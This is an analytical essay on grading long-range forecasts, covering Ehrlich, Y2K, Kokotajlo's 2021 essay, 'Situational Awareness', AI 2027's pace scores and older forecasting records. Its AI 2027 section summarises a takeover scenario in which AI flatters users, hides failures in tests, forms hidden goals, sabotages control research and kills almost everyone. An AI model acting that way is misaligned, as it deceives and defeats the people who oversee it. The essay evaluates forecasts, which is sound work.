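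Famines killed millions of people in the 1970s, in countries such as Bangladesh and Cambodia, but not hundreds of millions. The world's death rate fell from about 12 per thousand people in the late 1960s to about 10 in 1980. The Population Bomb also contained three scenarios that Ehrlich described as possibilities, and it would be unfair to count those as failed predictions. His forecast of mass starvation can fairly be judged as a prediction, because it had a date and a scale and he said it could not be avoided.

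Ehrlich had many of the traits on Clarke and Eddy's list. He was a respected scientist who used data, challenged common beliefs and felt a duty to speak out. He was also an expert on butterflies, not agriculture, and as a popular writer he was hardly ignored, which could count against him. But van Heerden would have faced similar questions if the levees had held, since he was a marine scientist and levees were a matter for engineers. Once people know the outcome, they can easily decide whose expertise was relevant.

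Farmers in India and Pakistan greatly increased their harvests by planting new varieties of wheat. Ehrlich's defenders can argue that such action prevented the famines he predicted, but plant breeders had been developing those varieties since the 1940s, and India imported 18,000 tonnes of the seed in 1966, two years before his book appeared. The farmers' success also contradicts his statement that nothing could prevent a higher death rate.

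### Y2K and disasters that people prevent

The argument that action prevented a disaster is sometimes correct, and the best-known example is the year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K. To save memory, programmers had often stored years as two digits, so a computer might read "00" as 1900. A program that calculated age by subtracting the birth year from the current year would give someone born in 1945 an age of 54 in 1999 and minus 45 in 2000. Specialists warned that such errors could disrupt banks, power supplies and government payments. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars finding and fixing them.

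The year 2000 computer bug was real, although very little went wrong on 1 January 2000 and many people concluded that the experts had invented or exaggerated the danger. It had already caused failures before the deadline. In 1997 a Michigan grocer sued a supplier because his cash registers crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. Engineers could also set a computer's clock forward and watch what failed. Some errors they missed did serious harm. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome.

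Y2K illustrates a bias that makes foresight look worse than it is. Suppose experts give 100 warnings, 20 of which describe a real danger, and officials prevent half of those 20 disasters. An observer who counts only visible disasters will conclude that ten warnings were right and 90 were false alarms, although ten of those 90 were also right. If officials had prevented all 20 disasters, the experts would appear to have been wrong every time. *Warnings* has the opposite problem, because Clarke and Eddy started from disasters that nobody had stopped.

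Anyone whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can claim that the warning prevented it, so the claim needs evidence that the danger existed and that somebody removed it. For Y2K, the faulty programs and the records of their repair provide that evidence. The swine flu alarm of 1976 fails this test because the virus had stopped spreading months before vaccinations began. The nuclear war that never happened is much harder to judge, since nobody could test how the Cold War would have gone without the warnings.

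It is less clear how much of the Y2K spending was necessary. Italy and Russia had prepared far less than the United States or Britain, yet they also had few serious failures. This was partly because they depended less on computers and benefited from corrections that international software companies had already made. They could also repair many small faults after they appeared, often for much less than searching every system beforehand would have cost. The warning was true and much of the work was useful, but some of the money probably went on problems that technicians could have fixed in early January 2000.

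## AI forecasts that can already be graded

Writers of AI scenarios already have their own success story. In August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo posted "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay describing how AI might develop in each year from 2022 to 2026. The blogger Scott Alexander sums up the result as "He got it all right" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, then qualifies this with a list of misses. The essay is easier to check than Shell's scenarios because Kokotajlo published it when he wrote it and attached a year to each claim.

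### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo went through the essay with interviewer Clara Collier in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). These are some of the essay's clearest claims.

| Year in the essay | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Excitement about AI builds | Right |
| 2023 | Companies earn back training costs of over $100 million within about a year | Right |
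| 2024 | The US and China fight over access to chips | Right, but the main US restrictions came in late 2022 |
| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | Wrong, the shortage got worse |
| 2024–2026 | AI propaganda and censorship drive political groups onto separate online platforms | Mostly wrong |
| 2025 | Letting models work longer matters more than making them bigger | Mostly right |
| 2025 | AI learns to act on its own by playing games such as Diplomacy | Right about capable agents, wrong about how companies would train them |
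| 2026 | AI assistants arrive and play video games with their users | Right about assistants, wrong about games |

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) is the fullest outside count, covering every claim about 2022–2024 that its author considered gradable. According to its yearly tallies, 19 of 35 claims were right, nine were partly right or ambiguous, and seven were wrong. The share entirely right fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024.

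The grader spent only about an hour on the scoring, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after hearing from Eli Lifland, a colleague of Kokotajlo's. The post's totals also don't add up. Its total row contains 33 claims, and it gives an average score of 1.43 out of 2, while the yearly tallies imply 1.34. These errors are too small to change the general finding that the forecast was good but became less accurate for later years.

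Graders disagree about some claims. Kokotajlo wrote that companies would not train substantially bigger models in 2024. The outside grader counted this among his most impressive predictions, but Collier counted it as a miss, and Kokotajlo agreed with her. The outside grader also listed the claim that excitement about AI would fade in 2024 among those that seemed furthest off, but a reader replied that it was "completely on the money".

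Later summaries have made the forecast look slightly more accurate than it was, as they did with Shell's. When Kokotajlo and his colleagues introduced a new scenario in 2025, they cited four of his successes, beginning with "chain-of-thought", in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. He had described models that write notes to themselves, but he had also written that in 2024 this would not work "nearly as well as hoped", because the models would get distracted. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason in this way, which did far better at mathematics than its predecessors. Kokotajlo had predicted the technique but expected it to succeed slightly later than it did.

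Nobody has counted the similar essays that people wrote around 2021 and then forgot. Suppose each had a 1 in 20 chance of turning out as well as Kokotajlo's by luck. The chance that at least one would do so is 64% if people wrote 20 of them, but 14% if they wrote only three. Kokotajlo told Asterisk that detailed year-by-year stories are "quite rare", which favours the smaller number. He therefore deserves more credit than the designers of a pandemic exercise that was one of dozens. His essay also made dozens of claims, so its success does not depend on one lucky match.

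Some readers have asked whether the essay simply recorded what the best-informed AI researchers already expected. If it did, the forecast is just as accurate, but those researchers share the credit. Their expectations were unusual. In 2021 the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI score in June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The forecasters expected about 13%, and the actual score was 50%.

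The annual State of AI Report provides another comparison, because its record began before anyone knew which forecasts would succeed. It has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025, each for the following 12 months, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. With half credit for partial hits, it scored 57%. Kokotajlo scored 67% on the same basis, over a longer period. But the report deliberately predicts unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition, whereas some of Kokotajlo's predictions were easy, such as that excitement about AI would grow.

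The essay's benefits are harder to identify. It gave Kokotajlo a reputation that helped his later work get attention, but there is no well-documented case of a company or government making a better decision between 2021 and 2026 because of it.

### "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. He argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", that companies would build trillion-dollar computing clusters, and that the US government would start its own AGI project in 2027 or 2028.

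*Situational Awareness a Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) assesses eight of Aschenbrenner's main predictions. Three were on track in mid-2026: growth in AI's office-work abilities, progress in computing power and algorithms, and investment, which had exceeded his projections. One was wrong, two were open, and two were too early to judge: an intelligence explosion in 2027–2029 and superintelligence in the 2030s. Three of the four predictions with a verdict were therefore on track, but none of the four tests what he said would happen after AGI.

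The failed prediction was that open models, which anyone can download, would fade as American companies kept their best methods secret. By mid-2026 Chinese open models were only about three to six months behind the leading companies. Aschenbrenner wanted the government to guard AI models like state secrets, but secrecy achieves less if rivals can download something similar a few months later. A reader objected that open models were still far enough behind for secrecy to be worthwhile. The grader had said in advance that a gap of more than about 18 months for two generations of models would change the verdict, so the two can settle the disagreement later.

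*How did Leopold do?* (Harris, 2026) calls revenue Aschenbrenner's clearest miss. He had predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the most generous estimate in March was $60 billion. Readers pointed out that his essay's central claim about an arms race between the United States and China had little support. Harris had initially given this claim too little attention and added a section on it after their comments.

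Anthropic's model Claude did most of the analysis for Harris and much of the research for the scorecard. This makes grading cheap, but a model made by a leading AI company is not obviously neutral when grading predictions about AI companies. Models can also grade badly. When the outside grader of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay tried an OpenAI model from early 2025, the model's scores differed from the grader's by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2, and it confidently graded a prediction about 2030, which could not be graded yet. Newer models are much better, but people still need to check their grades.

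Aschenbrenner started an investment fund based on his forecast. Its returns could show that he was right about investment in AI before the market was, but they would be little evidence of whether governments should follow his advice on security.

### AI 2027 and its pace

Kokotajlo, Lifland and three colleagues wrote that their goal in *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was "predictive accuracy", whereas most scenario writers deny that they are predicting anything. *AI 2027* includes figures for revenue, computing power and test scores so that people can check them.

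In the scenario, AI agents in 2025 are impressive but unreliable. By early 2026 they speed up the leading company's progress on algorithms by 50%. China brings its AI companies together in mid-2026 and steals the leading American model in early 2027. AI then automates AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The story splits when signs appear that the AI is working against its makers, and a committee has to decide whether to slow down. If the committee keeps racing, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. If it slows down, the company builds AI that does what people want.

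The AI 2027 group did not think their exact story was likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says they tried to choose the most likely course for the main developments, such as the timing and the government's role, and then had to fill in details that were each improbable. They gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI develops in the story. The date was their single most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

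Lifland also explains why a forecaster should not just choose the most likely event for every month. If a shocking event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely story for any single month leaves it out. But the chance of at least one such event in three years is about 67%, so a story with no such event would be too calm. He thinks AI 2027 probably had too few shocks.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It calculated a pace for each quantitative prediction. For example, if an indicator takes nine months to reach a level that the scenario predicted it would reach in six, the pace is 67%. The group estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

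The 65% depends on how the group averaged the results. It first combined predictions of the same kind and then averaged across the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Counting all 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred to average by category because seven predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. This choice is reasonable, and it made the group's own forecast look worse.

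The individual forecasts varied widely in accuracy. The group expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether AI can fix real software faults, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The company's value reached $500 billion in October, but the scenario had a leading company reaching that value in June. The group also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the lead was at most about two months.

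One result depends on which document counts as the forecast. The research organisation METR tracks how long a coding task AI can complete 80% of the time, measuring length by the time a skilled person needs. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as the main projection from the forecasters' April 2025 model. But the graph they had published contained an error, and progress was only 0.66 times as fast as that graph implied. A strict grader would use the graph, because that is what readers saw before the outcome.

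In a discussion at Second Thoughts, a critic pointed out another low score, 17% for how much AI speeds up software research. A member of the group replied that the score was low mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of the period. A lower starting point would leave AI further from the predicted level at the end of 2025, even if it had improved as quickly as predicted.

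Some of the successful predictions were also easy to make. The scenario came out in April 2025, so its predictions for mid-2025 were made only a few months ahead. The group admits that its description of how companies train models to follow written rules was already true at the time.

An outside tracker that follows 53 of the scenario's predictions reached a similar verdict in April 2026. It listed 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule, ten as on track, four as behind, 13 as emerging and nine as not yet testable. The first three groups contain 27 predictions, or 51% of the total. That share rises to 61% if the predictions that are not yet testable are excluded, and to 87% if the emerging ones are excluded too, so a success rate for AI 2027 is hard to interpret without knowing which predictions were counted.

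The group raised its estimate in August 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts progress at roughly 70–90% of the predicted pace, and Kokotajlo used 75%. But the group had removed older predictions from the calculation, including its poor predictions of mid-2025 test scores, so the rise from 65% to 75% does not measure how much faster AI was progressing. Dropping out-of-date indicators makes sense when estimating the current speed, but a grade of the original forecast should include the early misses.

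The group acknowledged its failures in the same update. China had not combined its AI companies or put most of its new chips into one project. The largest error was about public attention, which had not increased in the poll the group had chosen. Its members felt that people were talking about AI much more than a year earlier, but one of them accepted a reader's point that others should trust the poll over such impressions.

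Several more of the scenario's predictions can be graded by the end of 2026: the American stock market will rise 30% for the year, AI will use 2.5% of American electricity, and 10,000 people will protest against AI in Washington.

### The November estimate

After new evidence in November 2026, the group raised its estimate again, this time to a point ahead of the scenario. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate that AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the historical rate, a level that AI 2027 does not reach until five months later.

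This estimate is much less certain than a test score. METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, with the same share due to AI, the speed-up from AI would be only about 1.2. The scenario reaches roughly that level in early 2026, when AI makes algorithmic progress 50% faster. Algorithms supply about half of all progress, so progress as a whole is about 25% faster. Within METR's range, Anthropic could be well ahead of the scenario or most of a year behind it.

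Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported simply that Anthropic was working about twice as fast as a year earlier.

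The estimate counts against the group's more recent forecasts. In August, even using its most aggressive model, the group had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at less than 4%. If METR's central figure is right, the 2025 scenario was closer on this point than the model the group built later. Forecasters who make enough forecasts should expect a few 4% events, but this one concerned the process that drives the whole scenario. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge the error and list possible causes, but could not reach a firm conclusion.

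They now think AI that can replace all human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. In February, Kokotajlo's median date for automating all coding, an easier step, was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Changing a forecast in response to evidence is good practice, but after so many updates, the group will be able to point to an accurate forecast whether the breakthrough comes in 2027 or 2031. A fair grade would cover every forecast, weighted by how long the group held it.

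### What a pace score cannot test

AI 2027 is best known for the ending in which AI takes over and kills almost everyone. This ending and the hopeful one share the same events up to the committee's decision in 2027, and every prediction graded so far belongs to that shared part. The likelihood ratio between the two endings is therefore exactly 1 whether the pace is 65% or 100%, so a high pace score does not make the takeover ending more likely than the hopeful one.

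The pace of AI progress affects how soon a takeover could become possible. Suppose two people both think there is a 40% chance that AI capable of taking over will exist by 2030. One thinks there is a 10% chance that such an AI would take over, and the other thinks there is a 70% chance, so their overall estimates are 4% and 28%. If faster progress persuades both to raise the 40% to 80%, their overall estimates double to 8% and 56%. Both should be more worried, but they still disagree just as much about what a capable AI would do.

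Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote that their forecast through 2026 was "substantially more grounded" than the rest, because they could extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 the story depends on AI speeding up its own development, and they thought it plausible that this stage would go five times faster or slower than they described. They had no comparable trend for predicting an AI's goals or whether people could control it.

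The scoring method also turns most disappointments into delays. After checking whether events are "roughly on track", the group adjusts its dates to match the observed pace. At 65% of the predicted pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to January 2027 become about 32, so the rapid automation of research would begin in late 2027. This is a useful way to update a forecast, but the group should say in advance how slow a pace, or which missed events, would make it abandon the story. The method can still detect some failures, since the pace would have been close to zero if revenue had collapsed or test scores had stopped rising in 2025.

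Researchers can look for more direct evidence that AI is heading toward a takeover by checking for each stage in the scenario. The AI first flatters its users and hides failures in staged tests, then develops stable goals of its own, and later sabotages research meant to control it. The group's February grading covers only the mildest stage, and most of what it describes was already happening when the scenario came out. A real system that pursued the same hidden goal across many situations would be much stronger evidence for the takeover ending than another rise in revenue.

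*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a podcast discussion between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo puts the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, and Erdil puts it at about 20%. If it happens, the odds that Kokotajlo is the better guide should rise by a factor of at least 2.5. If it does not, the odds should move towards Erdil by a factor of at least 1.6. Neither outcome would settle their other disagreement, which was about how well such AI would treat people and how much comfort to take from the fact that current systems mostly seem nice.

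Kokotajlo's 2021 essay has the same limitation as evidence for AI 2027. When Collier asked how much the essay should raise her confidence in the later scenario, he answered "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He pointed out that AI 2027 covers fewer years but many more changes in technology. The essay's success is a good reason to listen to him about what AI companies will try next, but it is weaker evidence about how a superintelligent system would behave, which nothing in the essay tested. His predictions about society have also been less accurate than his predictions about technology, as the failed ones about propaganda show.

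### Forecasts that were too cautious

Many AI forecasters have underestimated progress, although the gradings of AI 2027 could suggest that they usually overestimate it. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts in subjects such as AI or biology, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about long-term threats, especially AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

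By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could grade 38 of the tournament's short-term questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results that occurred.

| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
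| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the first three results were independent, they would favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 17 to 1. But all three depended heavily on the rapid improvement of language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to three. Focusing on these questions would also repeat the mistake of judging forecasters by their most striking results. Over all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate. The table shows that superforecasters made a large error about AI despite their general skill, but not that the experts were right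 about extinction.

The olympiad forecast now looks even more cautious. Olympiad problems are extremely hard for school students, but they have known solutions, and a contestant has about 90 minutes for each. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which computer scientists had tried to settle for more than 20 years. In November 2026 AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. A government relying on the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast would have had little reason in 2022 to plan for such results by 2026.

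Giving a low probability to something that later happens is not necessarily a mistake, because unlikely things sometimes happen. It is more worrying that forecasters were surprised in the same direction on all four measures, as Steinhardt's forecasters had been a year earlier. But someone who responds by doubling every estimate of AI progress could make the opposite error, as American intelligence did when it overcorrected on Soviet missiles.

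At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict several measures of AI progress for that year, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the results. Respondents were too optimistic about one technical test, expecting the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year when it reached 81%. But they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. Kokotajlo's group made the same two errors, though it missed the test score by more than the survey respondents did and revenue by less.

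*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) uses a simple design that makes this kind of bias easier to see. It names two tasks in each of five areas, including mathematics and video games. The forecaster gave AI about an 80% chance of doing one task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing the other, harder one. If these probabilities are right, AI should manage about five of the ten tasks. Nine successes would suggest that the forecasts were too cautious, and only one would suggest too much excitement, although ten related forecasts are too few to prove either.

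### The British government's scenarios

In 2023, the Government Office for Science took a different approach from AI 2027, developing five scenarios for 2030 without assigning probabilities or offering a single best guess. In one, companies release powerful but unpredictable open models, leading to serious accidents and misuse. In another, automation disrupts jobs and provokes a public backlash. The others describe a "Wild West" of many moderately capable systems, a system so general that nobody can fully evaluate it, and a future in which AI disappoints its investors.

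By late 2026, the scenario in which AI disappointed looked the least like the real world. That tells us little about the office's foresight, because the five scenarios ranged from slow progress to systems beyond anyone's ability to test, and almost any outcome would have resembled one of them. Nobody can calculate a pace for such a set either. The scenarios could still have been useful if they led officials to notice that a policy would fail in one of them, but only records of the policy discussions could show that.

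The office deliberately left out futures in which AI was largely benign. This makes sense for officials looking for problems, since a world where everything goes well reveals little about a weak policy. But it means the scenarios are not a sample of what was likely, and the number that contain serious trouble reflects the office's choice rather than the danger of AI. The choice also exposes the scenarios to survivorship bias, since people will probably remember them only if AI causes a crisis.

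In June 2026 the office replaced the scenarios, three and a half years before the date they described. Officials need current assumptions to plan, and scenarios written in 2023 could not account for how quickly AI had improved since. But the older set is more useful for judging the method, because it was written before anyone knew what would happen. It should stay in the record until 2030, along with any notes on which policies officials tested against it.

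## What complete records show about accuracy and usefulness

Nobody can grade the British government's 2023 AI scenarios until 2030, but the target dates of several older sets of forecasts have already passed. These sets are all imperfect, since researchers assembled some of them afterwards and most contain no probabilities. But they include the forecasts that failed, so they are a better guide to long-range foresight than the stories about Shell or Event 201.

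### Four records that keep their misses

After the Soviet Union collapsed, several American writers predicted what weapons armies would have in 2020. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collects 81 of these forecasts from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a defence analyst's book, an Army planning project and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). They gave a forecast a 1 if a system of that kind had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use anywhere in the world, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76.

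Japan has a much larger record. About every five years since 1971, its government has run a Delphi survey, in which experts answer the same questions at least twice and see a summary of everyone's answers in between. Each survey asks when hundreds of possible developments, called topics, will happen over the next 30 years or so. Panels of experts later checked the first five surveys and judged that about 70% of the topics had come true at least partly, according to Yokoo's *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (2011). Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) reports a similar rate in a newer check of 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys, again about 70%.

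In 2009, conservation scientists carried out a horizon scan and chose 15 little-known issues that might greatly affect the world's biodiversity. *Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) followed each issue through the scientific literature and the news. It concluded that five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had a low effect, and three had not emerged.

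The fourth record is the only one with probabilities. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last forecast period ended in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) compared specialists in each subject with well-educated generalists.

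| Record | Size | Years ahead | Graders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military technology for 2020 | 81 forecasts | 20–29 | Ten US Army scientists | Average score of 0.76 out of 1 |
| Japan's first five surveys | More than 4,000 topics | Up to about 30 | Panels of Japanese experts | About 70% came true at least partly |
| Conservation scan | 15 issues | 10 | The scan's own organisers | 11 had moderate or widespread effects |
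| Nuclear weapons and borders | 82 questions | 5, 10 and 25 | The researchers, from public events | Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders |

### Why the results cannot be averaged

The first three results all lie between 70% and 76%. Kott and Perconti mention another at 72%, from a 1981 study that predicted which of 18 developments in mental health care would happen and got 13 right. The agreement between these figures is mostly a coincidence, so it doesn't show that experts are right about seven times out of ten. Tossing a coin would get nine of the 18 mental health predictions right on average. Nobody knows how many predictions on the other lists an ordinary newspaper reader, or someone tossing a coin, would have got right.

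Partial credit explains much of the Japanese figure. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) shows how graders judged each survey about 20 years later.

| Survey | Fully came true | Partly came true | Did not come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
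| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The success rate of the 1992 survey is therefore either 10% or 68%, depending on whether partial successes count. Some of the partial successes look generously graded. One topic was that human efforts would help to balance the earth's heat budget, which experts expected in 2016. The graders considered this partly achieved by the end of 2009, when the planet was still warming.

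A strict count can also be unfair. In 1992 the experts expected car navigation based on an optical-fibre gyrocompass to be common by 2004. The forecast failed because drivers got satellite navigation instead, but a carmaker that had prepared for electronic navigation would have been right. The falling share of full successes also does not prove that Japan's experts got worse. According to the Institute for Future Engineering, later surveys asked more often whether a technology would be in widespread use, which depends on social conditions and is harder to judge. The 20-year check also included topics that the experts had expected to take more than 20 years.

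The treatment of dates matters even more. In a 2013 study of technology forecasts, Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if its date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's length, so an event predicted 20 years ahead had to happen within six years of the predicted date. Only 14% of forecasts made more than ten years ahead passed. Kott and Perconti asked only whether a technology existed by 2020, so a weapon that appeared in 2003 counted as a full success. The gap between their 76% and Fye's 14% mainly reflects these different rules.

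The Japanese graders did not check whether topics came true in the predicted year. Yokoo explains that they often could not determine the year in which a topic had come true. This is a serious gap because the year was the experts' main forecast. The organisers had already chosen the topics, so the 70% reflects how well they chose more than how well thousands of experts answered.

The forecasts that can be checked vary in accuracy. In 1977, experts expected doctors to be able to stop cancer from spreading by 1993. Each later survey gave a later date, and the one published in 2010 gave 2023 for the technique and 2032 for its general use. A health ministry that planned around these dates would have been too early every time. For cloning, an older forecast was more accurate than a later one. Experts in the 1971 survey expected scientists to clone laboratory animals from ordinary body cells by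 2000, three years after researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. Experts in the sixth survey, who answered just before that announcement, expected the cloning of livestock in 2015. Yokoo blames the method, because reporting the median answer hides the few people who see a breakthrough coming.

The mix of subjects also affects the average score. In the military study, forecasts about sensors, computer networks and electronic warfare scored 0.87, while forecasts about weapons, vehicles and protection scored 0.65. The average would have been about 0.83 if four-fifths of the forecasts had been in the first group, and about 0.69 if only one-fifth had been. In Japan's surveys, a high share of the information technology topics came true in full, while transport and energy topics did poorly. If partial successes count too, the fields closest to human life, such as medicine and the environment,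 had the high scores. Herman Kahn's forecasts for 2000 were also most accurate on computers and communications. The greater accuracy of forecasts about information technology is therefore fairly well supported, though all three records cover decades in which computers improved unusually fast.

Some forecasts were also much easier than others. One of the 81 military forecasts, from a book published in 2000, was that armies would use computers widely on the battlefield. Others contradicted each other. One writer expected no laser weapons on aircraft or ground vehicles, while two expected an aircraft to carry a laser that could shoot down another aircraft. Forecasts like these are weak evidence of skill, but they count as much towards the average as difficult ones. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How feasible is long range forecasting* complains that people keep treating feasibility as a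 yes-or-no question, and the differences between these records support the complaint.

### Developments that nobody predicted

All of these percentages except Tetlock's measure how many predictions came true. A planner also needs to know how many of the important developments were predicted. If a writer predicts ten new weapons and eight appear, the writer's accuracy is 80%. But if armies adopted 40 important new weapons in the same period, the writer predicted only 20% of them. Kott and Perconti did not count such omissions and call this perhaps the most profound limitation of their study, because an army can lose a war to a weapon it never thought about.

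Tetlock fixed the list of countries in advance, so his results show both the false alarms and the changes forecasters missed. The following figures come from the study's counts of forecasts above and below 50%.

| Forecasters | Actual changes to which they gave more than 50% | Forecasts above 50% that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists on nuclear weapons | 74% | 23% |
| Generalists on nuclear weapons | 41% | 45% |
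| Specialists on borders | 37% | 24% |
| Generalists on borders | 34% | 27% |

The nuclear specialists caught almost twice as many of the changes as the generalists and raised false alarms half as often. One of them wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan both tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

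The border specialists, by contrast, were hardly better than the generalists, and both groups missed about two-thirds of the changes. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, the researchers' reply to commentators, says the study undercuts the common view that specialists struggle to beat well-informed generalists. The results on nuclear weapons do undercut that view, but the results on borders fit it well. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the physics and engineering needed to build a bomb follow better-understood rules than the politics of secession.

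Even the good result rests on little evidence. Only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers, so the 74% comes from many forecasts about the same few events. The forecasters also judged roughly one country a minute and could choose only multiples of 10%. The researchers picked slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasting a chance, and they admit to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". They first asked about borders in 1997, so the forecasters were not tested on the breakups of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia several years earlier, which would have been the hardest to predict.

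Forecasters can also score well because a rare disaster did not happen. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 11% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, while the others gave 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists would have scored worse with the same reasoning, so this single outcome cannot show which group had the better estimate.

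### Forecasts that nobody can grade

These four records are unusual because they could be graded. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) looked for large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that little could be learned from them. Open Philanthropy, where Muehlhauser worked, commissioned a further study of at least 400 long-range forecasts, but he also found its results hard to learn from.

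The first obstacle to grading the forecasts was vague wording. In 1964 some forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but they did not say how accurate these had to be or how many days ahead they had to reach. Next-day forecasts were already fairly reliable in 1964 and three-week forecasts are still unreliable, so a grader could defend almost any verdict. A 1972 forecast of 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air by 2000 is much more useful. The actual figure was about 370, so anyone can see that the forecast was slightly too high and decide whether the error matters.

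Kott and Perconti sensibly left out vague forecasts, such as a "growing role of information", so their 76% applies only to forecasts clear enough to grade. It may not apply to the rest of the same books, where a reader cannot tell what the writer expected.

Even a clearly worded prediction doesn't show how confident the forecaster was if it gives no probability. Suppose half of a forecaster's 100 predictions come true. Her confidence was right if she gave each one a 50% chance, but far too high if she gave each one 90%. If she wrote only that each development was "possible", nobody can tell whether she was overconfident, and she can defend herself whatever happens. Kott and Perconti had to remove such qualifiers to get statements they could grade, so they changed a claim that a technology might arrive if research went well into a claim that it would arrive. This was harsh on cautious writers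 when the technology never appeared and gave them too much credit when it did.

Muehlhauser also found that forecasters rarely had much reason to be accurate. As far as he could tell, the people who made or paid for even the best-known long-range studies had never gone back to check them. One exception is Japan's government, which has checked its old surveys since the early 1990s and published the results, including the long list of failures.

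### When forecasters grade themselves

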